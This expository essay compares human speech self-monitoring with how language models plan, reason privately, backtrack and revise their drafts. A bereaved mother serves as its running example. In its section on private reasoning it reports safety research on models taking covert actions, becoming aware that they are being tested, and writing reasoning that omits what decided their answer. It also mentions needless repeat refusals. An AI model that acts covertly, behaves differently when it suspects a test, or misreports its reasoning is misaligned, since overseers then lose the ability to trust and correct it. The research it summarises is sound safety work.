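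To study suppression, the researchers compared word pairs that become vulgar when their first sounds are exchanged, such as "tool kits," with pairs that do not, such as "tool carts." Participants made fewer vulgar slips than harmless ones. Their skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of arousal, when a pair could have produced a vulgar slip, even if they said the right words. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) took this to show that the taboo words were present in inner speech before the speakers edited them out.

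Later experiments have given mixed results. In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) ran a German version in which 32 students each read out 152 neutral and 152 taboo target pairs. The students slipped on 0.91% of the neutral targets and 0.43% of the taboo ones, or roughly 44 and 21 slips in the whole experiment. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on a small number of slips.

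*Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, a study of patients and a comparison group, also reports fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, and people took longer to start speaking when the target could produce a taboo word. But *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023), which collected 37 slips from 55 people in a French version of the task, found no significant difference between the two kinds. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which taboo slips were more common.

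Recordings of brain activity have not settled the matter. In the German experiment, the signal over the front of the head was more negative on taboo trials 600–800 milliseconds after the target appeared, which Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues interpreted as a sign of conflict between two speech plans. But the overall difference between the conditions was not significant, and follow-up tests found a significant difference at only one of six electrodes. The researchers also chose the time window after looking at where the recordings differed most.

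Teghipco, Okada and colleagues (2023) say in *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* that there is little strong direct evidence for internal correction. They scanned the brains of 34 people who silently recited tongue twisters, either moving their mouths or only imagining the words, and excluded every trial on which someone reported a mistake. An area on the left side of the brain that helps process words responded more strongly to sequences that tend to cause taboo slips than to those that tend to cause ordinary ones. The researchers infer that people had made the slips internally and corrected them.

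A simpler possibility is that a sequence that nearly spells out a taboo word brings that word to mind, and that thinking of it raises both the brain response and the skin response, whether or not the speaker drafted the slip. On a competition theory, the vulgar phrase could compete with the intended one and lose. The speaker would then have selected the right words in the first place, with no wrong version to delete.

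Either way, the experiments make it likely that social rules can affect speech before anyone hears it. But taboo words are an easy case, because the speaker can recognise them without considering who is listening. "You can have another baby" contains no taboo word, so to notice the problem the speaker has to think about how this particular woman will hear it.

### How late the inner check comes

Nooteboom and Quené doubt that speakers have time for much covert repair, at least of sound errors such as "bood geer" for "good beer". In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, they had Dutch speakers say tongue twisters quickly and measured how long the speakers took to stop after starting each error.

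These times fall into two groups, which the same researchers had earlier found to be about 500 milliseconds apart. Gauvin and Hartsuiker put the peak of the early group at around 140 milliseconds. That is too fast for someone reacting to the sound of their own voice, since hearing a word, recognising it as wrong and stopping would take an estimated 350–400 milliseconds. Speakers in the early group must therefore have detected the error in inner speech. In the late group, speakers noticed the error only after starting to say it.

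Speakers can detect an error before saying it and still say part of it, because stopping takes time and meanwhile the mouth has started to move. *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, by Nooteboom and Quené, gives "b.. good beer" as the typical result of successful inner detection. Here the speaker knew that "b" was wrong before saying it but couldn't stop in time.

Nooteboom and Quené conclude that covert repairs of sound errors are very rare and may not happen at all. They base this on the distribution of times between an error becoming audible and the speaker stopping. The number of cases tapers off as the times approach zero, so few cases seem to be missing. If speakers often stopped just before the error became audible, those cases would have times below zero and could not be recorded, and the distribution would be cut off abruptly at zero.

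This reasoning works against repairs that belong to the same process and finish slightly sooner. It can't rule out a separate process that removes errors well before speech begins, because that process would leave nothing to measure in recordings. The taboo experiments are supposed to be evidence of such a process. Nooteboom and Quené also limit their claim to sound errors. They allow that covert repair may be much more common for inappropriate words, and that it remains fully possible when people silently prepare what they will say later.

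Their timing results still help show how little time a speaker has to catch an error. Teghipco and colleagues put the normal speaking rate at about five syllables a second, so a check that comes half a second later lets through two or three more syllables. In the sentence to the bereaved mother, that is roughly the difference between stopping after "You" and stopping after "You can have".

Many replacements were ready when the speaker stopped. Among 233 errors that the experimenters had primed and the speakers had caught in inner speech, 35 were repaired with no measurable pause after the interruption. Nooteboom and Quené infer that the correct word had been active all along as a competitor, so the speaker did not have to build it again. Such quick repair works when the right word is already active, but it helps less when the speaker has chosen the wrong thing to say.

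To deal with that problem, the speaker needs to intervene earlier, while still deciding on the message. Levelt accepted that speakers may test a message before they put any of it into words, though he thought the evidence was better for checks on inner speech. A visitor who decides on the way to the mother's house not to talk about future children doesn't have to make that decision within half a second. None of these experiments measures that kind of planning, because the experimenter has already decided what the participant will say or describe.

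### Later words inside a language model

Levelt's corpus contains a sign that people have later words ready early. One speaker said, "Entrance to yellow, eh, to grey. Go on to yellow," naming the next colour too soon. This happened in 28 of the 187 colour errors that Levelt could test, compared with about 19 expected by chance. In 17 of the 28, the word came from the following sentence.

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it does many calculations for each one. The intermediate results, called activations, remain available when the model computes later tokens, so they could carry information about a word that it will not write until the end of the line.

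Anthropic looked for such information in 2025, in research summarised in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". That line had to make sense and rhyme, and the researchers expected Claude to write it word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

They found instead that the activations already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they removed "rabbit" from the activations, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These interventions matter more than the observation because they show that the early representation affected the whole line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*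 presented the result as a challenge to the idea that these systems are only sophisticated autocomplete.

*What's the plan?* (2026) applies a simpler test to many more models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers average a model's activations over prompts that lead to one rhyme, and separately over prompts that lead to another. They use the two averages to calculate a steering vector, which pushes the model from the first rhyme towards the second. They add this vector only at one token, such as the line break. If the rhyme several words later changes, information from that token must have influenced it. They also run the test on questions whose answer is a noun.

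They distinguish two kinds of planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance. In backward planning, it also chooses the words in between to suit the later one, such as writing "an" because "owl" is coming. Steering also changed the rhyme or the answer in these models and affected the words leading up to it.

The method favors positive results because, for each model and each pair of rhymes, the researchers try many layers and positions and keep the combination with the largest intended effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an early signal can control a later word, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on such a signal when nobody is steering it.

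In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) set out criteria for telling planning from improvisation and applied them to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. The model improvised on the same poem task that Claude had completed by planning. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. So even a model that can use a plan may not make one.

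Planning a word in advance also differs from checking it. Suppose a model represents "baby" before writing "You can have another". It has planned a tactless sentence, and the plan will help it write that sentence fluently. The rhyme experiments show that a model can look ahead, which is necessary for forethought about a sentence but does not ensure that the forethought is good. They give no evidence that a model considers how the reader will feel about the word it has planned.

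### Private reasoning

Models can also plan in words. A reasoning model can use its private reasoning to interpret the request, consider possible replies, draft some of them and look for faults. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that led to answers that scored well. The reasoning is private in the sense that it is not part of the reply, though some products show users the reasoning or a summary of it.

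The effect on the answer follows from the way models generate text. If $x$ is the user's message, $r$ is a piece of reasoning and $y$ is the answer, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The model first samples some reasoning and then samples an answer that depends on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model without reasoning has a 0.01 chance of writing "You can have another baby". With reasoning, it plans to offer the mother acknowledgement 90% of the time, and the chance falls to 0.001. The other 10% of the time it plans to offer hope for the future, and the chance rises to 0.05. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.006. Reasoning has reduced the risk by around 40%, and most of the remaining risk comes from cases where the model faithfully follows a bad plan.

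*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to use this kind of reasoning to apply a written safety policy. The researchers gave a reasoning model a request with the relevant part of the policy, and had it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also see the policy, scored the results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on the best examples, so that it had to learn to recall the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the second model again doing the scoring.

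In one example, a user writes in a simple code to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, works out which rule applies and refuses. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and o1 resisted more attempts to trick it than the earlier GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both measures suggests that o1 did more than refuse whenever it saw a suspicious phrase.

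In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research extended the method by training two models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the models also became more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

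Later in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against whatever policy a developer supplies. Because the policy is part of the input, the developer can change it without retraining the model. A bereavement charity could in principle add a rule against suggesting that another child would make up for the one who died. The model would then have to reason about whether a sentence suggests this, and could allow an answer to a woman who asks whether another pregnancy would be safe.

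All this work concerns written rules. Tact is harder to put into a rule, and a model can follow a sensible rule and still misjudge the reader. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 asked the bereaved father how he and his partner were doing, a question that would satisfy most written guidance on empathy.

The reasoning text may also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A paragraph of reasoning about the mother's grief is therefore some evidence that the model considered her grief, but it doesn't prove that the reply depends on that.

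### Does a revised draft count as forethought?

Suppose a model writes "You can have another baby" in its private reasoning, catches the mistake and sends only condolences. This fits the earlier definition of forethought, but someone who thinks revision can never replace planning will object that the definition assumes the point in dispute by counting revision as forethought. On this view, the model made a mistake and corrected it, and just happened to do so before sending its reply.

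One reason to count hidden revision as thinking ahead is that the mother cannot tell a deleted sentence from one the model never wrote, so the difference seems a poor basis for calling one reply thoughtful and the other not. Levelt's theory adds a second reason. If people check their inner speech in much the same way as they listen to others, a good part of what we call thinking before speaking consists of producing words silently and rejecting some. It would be odd to credit a person with forethought for this but not a machine that does something similar, including a model that uses a special token to discard its last few words while they are still hidden.

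Listeners can sometimes hear signs that a speaker planned or checked words before saying them. Levelt's 236 unclear repairs were audible on the tape as hesitations and repeated words, and people in the Tourette study started speaking later when they had a taboo word to avoid. The mother may also infer something from a long pause after "My son died." Such signs are harder to detect in written text. A user may notice that a chatbot takes longer to reply, but can't tell what the model considered.

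A more serious objection is that the first draft limits what the reviser will consider. Levelt found that speakers who restart usually keep much of the structure of what they had been saying, for example replacing "red" with "black" and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. Only 10 of his 959 repairs replaced the message with a different one. On this evidence, someone who drafts "You can have another baby" will tend to revise it to "In time, you may feel ready to try again", which is gentler but makes the same mistake.

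The evidence is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. First, the pictures fixed what Levelt's speakers had to convey, so the speakers rarely had reason to abandon a message. Second, speakers keep the old structure partly to help the listener connect the repair to the earlier words. If nobody has heard the first version, the reviser doesn't need to preserve any of it.

However, a sentence that a language model rejects in its reasoning stays in its input, where it may serve as a useful warning or pull the reply back towards the subject of future children. A system could avoid that pull by discarding the draft and starting again with only a note about what went wrong.

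The other objection is that planning involves choosing what to do as well as how to phrase it. A person who thinks before speaking to the mother could decide to console her, ask what her son was called, offer to ring her employer or just sit with her. Leibo and colleagues' questions about the situation and the speaker's role come before any choice of words. A reviser who already has a sentence may ask only whether it is acceptable, and an acceptable sentence about the future could still be the wrong thing to offer a woman who wants to talk about her son.

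A reviser can also question a draft's whole approach. An editor can tell an author not to send a letter, and a model can detect that its draft tries to cheer up someone who needed to be heard. Planners can also settle on a bad idea before they write a word. A model that has chosen "rabbit" at the line break will make the rest of the line fit that word, and a friend who has decided to be encouraging may steer a whole conversation to fit that decision.

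An unreleased draft can therefore count as forethought, but how much depends on what the check can change. If the check can change only the wording, the system has thought ahead about wording but has not examined the choice to talk about another baby. If it can also replace the draft with a different response, including a much shorter one or a question, it can do what planning would have done. It must still detect the problem, though, and Levelt's speakers missed more than half of their wrong colour names even though the right answer was in the picture they were describing.

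## Backtracking while an answer is being written

Backtracking lets a language model take back some of its words before finishing an answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) introduced the version that later safety researchers built on. They argued that developers cannot prevent every unsafe reply in advance, because people can ask for harmful things in endless ways. An unsafe reply may be easier for a model to recognise once part of it is written.

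### Starting the answer again

Zhang and colleagues added a special "reset" token. When the model generates it, the surrounding software discards everything written so far in that reply, and the user receives only what comes next. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging union workers to destroy company property. The model writes "Sure", resets, and then asks the user to explain what they want "in a non-violent way".

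The software removes the discarded words from the reply, but they stay in the model's input while it writes the new version. Even so, the replies after a reset were almost always safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the failed attempt can help the model.

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a safe reply $y^+$ and an unsafe reply $y^-$. The researchers took 1,367 of these from an existing collection of human preferences and mixed them with 12,260 ordinary helpfulness examples. They cut each unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the remaining opening to be unsafe. The opening had to be recognisably unsafe but short enough to teach the model to stop early.

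In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate good examples by minimising this loss, where $R$ is the reset token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(R\,y^+\mid x,\ \text{opening of }y^-)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the model more likely to reset and write the safe reply when it is partway through an unsafe one. The second makes it more likely to write the safe reply straight away. Neither term trains the model to write the unsafe opening, so it does not learn to make a mistake in order to correct it.

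The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers built two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply is better than the whole unsafe reply.
- A safe reply is better than the opening of that reply followed by a reset and an unsafe reply.

They then gave 1,033 harmful prompts to Gemma models with 2 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 billion. The comparison models had the same training data but no backtracking.

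| Model and training | Unsafe replies without backtracking | Unsafe replies with backtracking | How often the backtracking model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, first stage only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama, first stage only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

With both stages, backtracking made Llama about three and a half times safer. The paper's abstract reports a fourfold improvement from a baseline of 6.1%, but in the results, 6.1% is the figure for Gemma with backtracking. The main text uses 5.3%, which is Llama's baseline after the first stage only. Llama Guard 2 was used both to select the training examples and to evaluate the final replies, so these figures may not count kinds of harm that it fails to detect.

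The first stage did little for safety because the models hardly ever reset. They had learned what a repair looks like but not when to make one. After the second stage, Llama reset too often. It did so in about half of its replies to harmful prompts, though a similar model without backtracking gave unsafe replies only 5% of the time. When the researchers made the reset token far less likely, the share of unsafe replies doubled, which would put it at only about 3%. So most of the drafts the model threw away would probably have been safe.

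In one of these false positives, the model refuses a request with a reply that begins "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", then resets and refuses again in different words. The preference pairs did not discourage this, because none of them compared a safe reply with a needless reset that led to another safe reply. Zhang and colleagues considered adding such pairs but left them out for simplicity.

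On the harmful prompts, resetting made users wait an extra second on average for the first word they could keep. Making resets slightly less likely removed most of this delay and kept the model about as safe. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

The human equivalent of a reset would be to abandon a sentence and start again with something different to say. Levelt's speakers rarely did this, and when they did, a listener could hear what they had given up. In this respect a reset is closer to a covert repair, in which the listener notices at most a pause.

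Zhang and colleagues warn that backtracking depends on recognising a bad reply, and that unsafe text is often easier to recognise than a false claim or a mistake in reasoning. Even so, their model wrote a message in which a film director threatens an actor's career, without resetting. A tactless reply such as "You can have another baby" would be harder to catch, because the same words could be welcome in another conversation. To teach a model to catch such replies, developers would need pairs of tactful and tactless replies, and a classifier that could tell them apart.

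### Removing only the faulty words

A reset deletes good text along with the bad. If a model has written three kind paragraphs to the bereaved mother before it mentions another baby, a reset deletes all three. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of working code and then one offensive comment. Sel, Li and colleagues trained models to correct only the comment.

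A model trained with BSAFE generates a token that marks the start of a correction, copies the faulty words, generates a second token and writes the replacement. It then continues the answer. In one training example about what makes a good leader, "He is smart and confident" becomes "They are smart and confident." The method has separate tokens for different rules, such as those against racism and sexism, so a developer can make each kind of correction more or less frequent. For example, a medical researcher could switch off the rule against giving medical information.

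This is much closer to what people do in the middle of a turn. When Ken said "the bell r- the doorbell rang", he changed one word and kept the rest of his sentence. Repeating "the" helped his listeners hear where the new word belonged. BSAFE instead marks the place by repeating the wrong words. Software can use that copy to find what to delete, but a speaker who corrected a hurtful remark this way would say it twice.

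Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE's safety on replies that an attacker had begun for the model, so we can learn little from their results about how often a model catches a slip in an answer it has written entirely by itself. The training data also had a drawback that they did not detect at the time. In their 2025 paper, they reported no loss of ability on mathematics problems, but in a later test on chat questions, an AI judge preferred an ordinary model to one trained on BSAFE's data by 72% to 28%.

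*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) reports that later test. It replaces the copying with a shorter command. The model names the kind of violation, then issues "backtrack by x tokens". To remove "You can have another baby", a model would give the number of tokens in that sentence and continue from the condolences before it. The deleted words stay in the model's input, as they do after a reset. A system that streams its replies has to hold back a small buffer so that it can remove the words before the user sees them.

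They also changed the training data. They took good answers the model had written and inserted a harmful passage at a plausible point in each. Because they had the original answer, they knew exactly how many tokens the model should remove and how it should continue. With this data, the AI judge chose the backtracking model and the ordinary one almost equally often.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own replies, and a second language model, the critic, looked for violations and checked whether the first model had dealt with them. This let the model train on its own mistakes as well as those researchers had planted.

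Sel and colleagues tested five models on harmful queries that used no tricks to get around safety training. The original models gave unsafe answers to 24–28% of them. Reinforcement learning without backtracking reduced this to 22–25%, training on the new data alone reduced it to 14–17%, and the full method reduced it to 1–2%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Resetting, BSAFE and backtracking feedback also made models much more resistant to attacks meant to defeat their safety training.

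Local editing discards less text than a reset, but it keeps the plan that produced the mistake, as people do when they swap one word and keep the rest of the sentence. A reset lets the model try a different approach.

### Does the reward favour thinking ahead?

During reinforcement learning, Sel and colleagues gave each complete attempt one of five scores:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
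| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Removed a violation and finished with a safe, coherent and useful answer | +1.0 |
| Removed a violation, but the result was unsafe, incoherent or unhelpful | −0.2 |
| Removed text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer without backtracking | −1.0 |

A model that writes "You can have another baby" and then cleanly removes it earns +1.0, the same reward as a model that never writes the sentence. Sel and colleagues say that their reward encourages models to write safe content directly, but it does so only to the extent that repair sometimes fails.

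Suppose a first version contains a violation with probability $q$. The model catches the violation with probability $d$, and the repair then succeeds with probability $s$. If the model never removes text needlessly, its average reward is

$$1-q\,[\,2-d\,(0.8+1.2s)\,]$$

The part in square brackets is the average reward the model loses for each violation it makes. If it never catches violations, it loses 2 points for each one, the gap between +1.0 and −1.0. If it catches 90% and repairs 90% of those, it loses about 0.3 points per violation. If it catches and repairs all of them, it loses nothing, and the reward doesn't train the model to avoid them. So the better a model becomes at repair, the less this reward trains it to think ahead.

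Oddly, the reward also gives −0.2 to an answer that is still unsafe after a failed repair but −1.0 to an equally unsafe answer with no attempted repair, even though the failed repair doesn't help the user.

Another part of the training does favour prevention: the critic can trigger a strong extra penalty if the model reproduces a violation from the earlier training data. The paper gives no figure for this penalty, which covers only violations the researchers had already collected. A more general approach would be to reward a successful repair slightly less, perhaps with +0.9. A repair would still score far higher than an uncorrected violation, but lower than a clean first version.

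Equal rewards are reasonable if nobody reads the deleted words. The critic scores the text that remains after the deletion, so the training treats every repair as if it happened before anyone read the text. If the mother has already read the sentence, a reward of +1.0 is too high.

Sel and colleagues also tested how much a trained model had learned to avoid violations by blocking it from issuing the backtracking command. It then gave unsafe answers to 18% of the harmful queries, compared with 1% when it could backtrack, 24% for the original model, and 22% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without backtracking. About 6 of the 23 percentage points of improvement over the original model remained when the model could not backtrack, and the other 17 depended on repair.

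This is a single test with one small model, and blocking the command puts the model in a situation it did not train for. Still, learning to backtrack had not made its first versions worse. Similarly, Llama remained safer than its baseline in the reset experiment when the researchers made resets unlikely. In both cases, the models seem to have improved slightly at avoiding problems and much more at removing them.

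### When the checker makes mistakes

All these methods have to judge unfinished answers, and those judgments will sometimes be wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to those errors over a long text. A process verifier is a program that scores partial answers. Ideally, the score is the average quality of the finished answers the model would write from that point. If 70% of those answers would be acceptable, the partial answer should score 0.7.

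The simplest way to use a verifier is to multiply the model's probability for each possible next word by the verifier's score for the text with that word added, then pick a word at random in proportion to the results. This produces good answers in exactly the right proportions if the scores are perfect, but small errors in the scores build up.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings made of the letters a, b and c, where the only rule is to avoid c. With a perfect verifier, the system would choose a and b equally often. If the verifier instead scores strings ending in a 10% too high, the system chooses a about 52.4% of the time. Nobody would notice this in a string of 10 letters, but a string of 10,000 would have about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, and chance alone would usually shift the number by only about 50. Similarly, a verifier that slightly overrated cheerful sentences could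 make a long letter of condolence too cheerful, even if no single sentence looked wrong.

In their second example, the verifier runs one step late, so its score ignores the newest word. The score cannot help the system choose that word, but at the next step it can show that the word was a bad choice. Only a system that can delete words can use this information. Levelt's speakers were in a similar position if, as he supposed, they usually noticed a wrong word only after finishing it.

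The proposed remedy is an algorithm that sometimes deletes the last word at random. Write $y$ for the text so far, $p(w\mid y)$ for the model's probability of the next word $w$, and $\hat V$ for the verifier's score. When the algorithm makes a move partway through a text, the chance that it deletes the last word is

$$\frac{\hat V(y)}{\hat V(y)+\sum_w p(w\mid y)\,\hat V(yw)}$$

The sum is the average score of the possible continuations. If the text scores 0.6 and its continuations also average 0.6, the algorithm deletes a word half the time. If they average only 0.2, the text was less promising than it looked, and the chance of deletion rises to 75%.

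This keeps errors from building up because the algorithm uses the same verifier score to add text and to delete it. If the verifier overrates a piece of text, the algorithm is more likely to write it but also more likely to delete it afterwards, and the two effects cancel out over many moves.

Backtracking takes a great deal of extra work. The number of moves that the proof requires grows with at least the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long needs about four times as many or more. The strongest result also assumes that the system can score finished answers exactly and that its scores for partial answers are never wrong by more than a fixed factor. A computer can do this kind of exact scoring for one of the tests, checking whether brackets balance, but nobody has an exact score for whether a reply will comfort a grieving parent.

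*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows how much backtracking can reduce the work needed when the checker is perfect. If a task has 20 steps and each has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that recognises a dead end immediately and retries only the latest step needs about 40 steps on average, while one that can only start again from the beginning needs roughly a million attempts. The paper also proves that, with a perfect checker, the best method never has to withdraw more than the latest step.

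That result supports the human habit of repairing speech promptly and locally, but it depends on noticing the trouble at once. Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can fail if the checker makes small errors in the worst possible places, though it can still hold if the errors are random and average out. A checker that applies the wrong criterion can even make answers worse. In one case from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a model answered a question about dictionary guide words correctly on its own, but incorrectly with a verifier that confused alphabetical order with similarity of meaning.

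### Rewriting earlier words

A model that writes from left to right can replace an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) adapts the random-deletion algorithm to diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order. The adapted version can turn any word back into a blank and refill it without changing the later words. On a task that involved repairing strings of brackets, it reached nearly perfect accuracy with far fewer moves than left-to-right backtracking.

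Most diffusion models cannot backtrack by default. They fill several blanks at once, choosing each word independently of the others chosen in the same step. A model that gives similar probabilities to "thinking of you" and "here for you" might therefore write "thinking for you". Standard decoding then leaves those words fixed, even when later words make the mistake obvious.

Developers can let the model overwrite a doubtful word directly or have it blank the word again and wait for more context, as *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) recommends. With either method, changing several words at once can introduce new errors. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "1+2=4". Changing either the 4 or the 2 to a 3 corrects the sum. But if a model changes the 4 to a 3 and the 2 to a 1 at the same time, it gets "1+1=3".

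Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, trained models to decide which words to fill in, which to change and what to write. They then varied when a small model could make changes while solving school mathematics problems:

| When the model could change earlier words | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 19.0% |
| At any time | 26.5% |
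| After filling 60% of the answer | 28.4% |
| After filling 90% of the answer | 30.6% |

Waiting helped because the model could judge each word against more of the answer. In a separate measurement, moving the starting point from 60% to 90% also roughly halved the number of changes per answer. Levelt's speakers also caught more of their wrong colour words late in a phrase than early, though he attributed this to their having more attention to spare.

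Learning to keep correct words mattered even more. Zheng and colleagues normally trained the model to do this as well as to fix wrong words. When filling eight blanks at a time, the model solved 44% of the problems, while a version that had not learned to keep correct words solved under 8%. Revision can easily introduce more errors than it fixes, so a model that revises its own words needs to be good at recognising the correct ones. The fully trained models left nearly 99% of their words unchanged after first writing them.

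*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) also used this kind of revision for safety, reducing unsafe continuations of 600 provocative prompts from 38.6% to 29.4%. A rival method reduced them to 22.4%, but its text was much less natural by a standard statistical measure. These results are weaker than those for backtracking feedback, although the models and tests differed.

Speech has nothing quite like this, and the nearest human equivalent is editing a message before posting it. The closest machine equivalent to spoken repair is *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text. It trains the model to stop just before a risky word, say something like "I should stop here", and continue safely, leaving the earlier words in place. If the model replied "You can have another... I should stop here", the mother would be spared the last word, but she would know that the model had been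 about to say it.

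## Critique and revision of a finished draft

In critique-and-revise, the model finishes a draft, criticises it and then rewrites it. A model that backtracks has to judge a sentence before it has written the rest of the reply, but with a finished draft the model can check whether the mention of another baby was unprompted or answered something the mother had asked. The mother has to wait, though, while the model writes a draft, a critique and a new version.

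If the system sends only the final version, the model can revise its draft before the reader sees it. The result then depends on whether the model detects problems and fixes them cleanly. Researchers have measured how often models fail at this, mostly using questions with known answers.

### Draft, feedback, new draft

Later studies of critique and revision usually start from the method in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). *Self-Refine* compares the method to writing an email. Someone types "Send me the data ASAP", realises that it may sound rude, and rewrites it to begin "Hi Ashley, could you please".

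In Self-Refine, one model $\mathcal{M}$ writes, criticises and rewrites, with a different prompt for each job. If $x$ is the user's message and $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ revisions, the feedback $f_t$ and the next draft are

$$f_t=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{feedback}},x,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}},x,y_0,f_0,\dots,y_t,f_t)$$

where each $p$ is a prompt. The model sees all its earlier drafts and feedback when it rewrites, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds.

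The model needs no extra training, but the feedback prompt contains examples of good criticism, which picks out particular words and suggests a change. In one case, a user mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the draft reply is that the game is a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the draft doesn't explain how to play and shows little understanding of the user's needs. The revised reply describes the skills involved and asks whether the user has played before.

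Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. These are four of the results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model:

| Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence that includes 20–30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

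The conversation figures are the shares of comparisons each version won. Madaan and colleagues had people compare some of the outputs without knowing which version was which, and also used GPT-4 as a judge.

Revision hardly helped with mathematics because the models rarely detected their mistakes. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but its feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gains rose to more than 5 percentage points.

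The quality of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback and 31.2% with general advice. It scored zero with no feedback, even though it could rewrite its draft several times.

### Noticing, locating and fixing

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) challenged the idea that models can improve their own reasoning. Huang's team found that models frequently fail to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026). Critics also argued that some earlier successes had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

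Revision without any new outside information is called intrinsic self-correction. Even if a model is told only that its answer is wrong, it no longer has to detect the error itself. Correct answers also stay unchanged, because the model revises only the wrong ones.

After a model detects a problem in its draft, it has to locate the problem and fix it. It might detect that its reply to the mother is cold without identifying the sentence about another baby as the cause. It might also find that sentence and replace it with "You're still young", which is no better.

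Models can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models could not reliably find errors in reasoning but could correct them when shown where they were. This suggests that improving how models find errors would help more than improving how they correct them.

Small models can struggle even with a lot of help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) took questions that models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters had got wrong. They showed each model its own reasoning and the right answer, and asked it to write itself a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

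The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Many were too general or illogical, and longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. So even with the right answer and the information that its own is wrong, a model may be unable to explain its mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested only small models, so larger ones may do better.

### Feedback from outside

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met exact rules, such as having a certain number of words or ending a sentence with a given word. After each draft, a program listed every rule the text still broke, so the models didn't have to notice or locate errors themselves. They could revise up to eight times.

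Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest models can therefore fix almost any problem of this kind once a program identifies it, while the weaker ones often fail even with perfect feedback.

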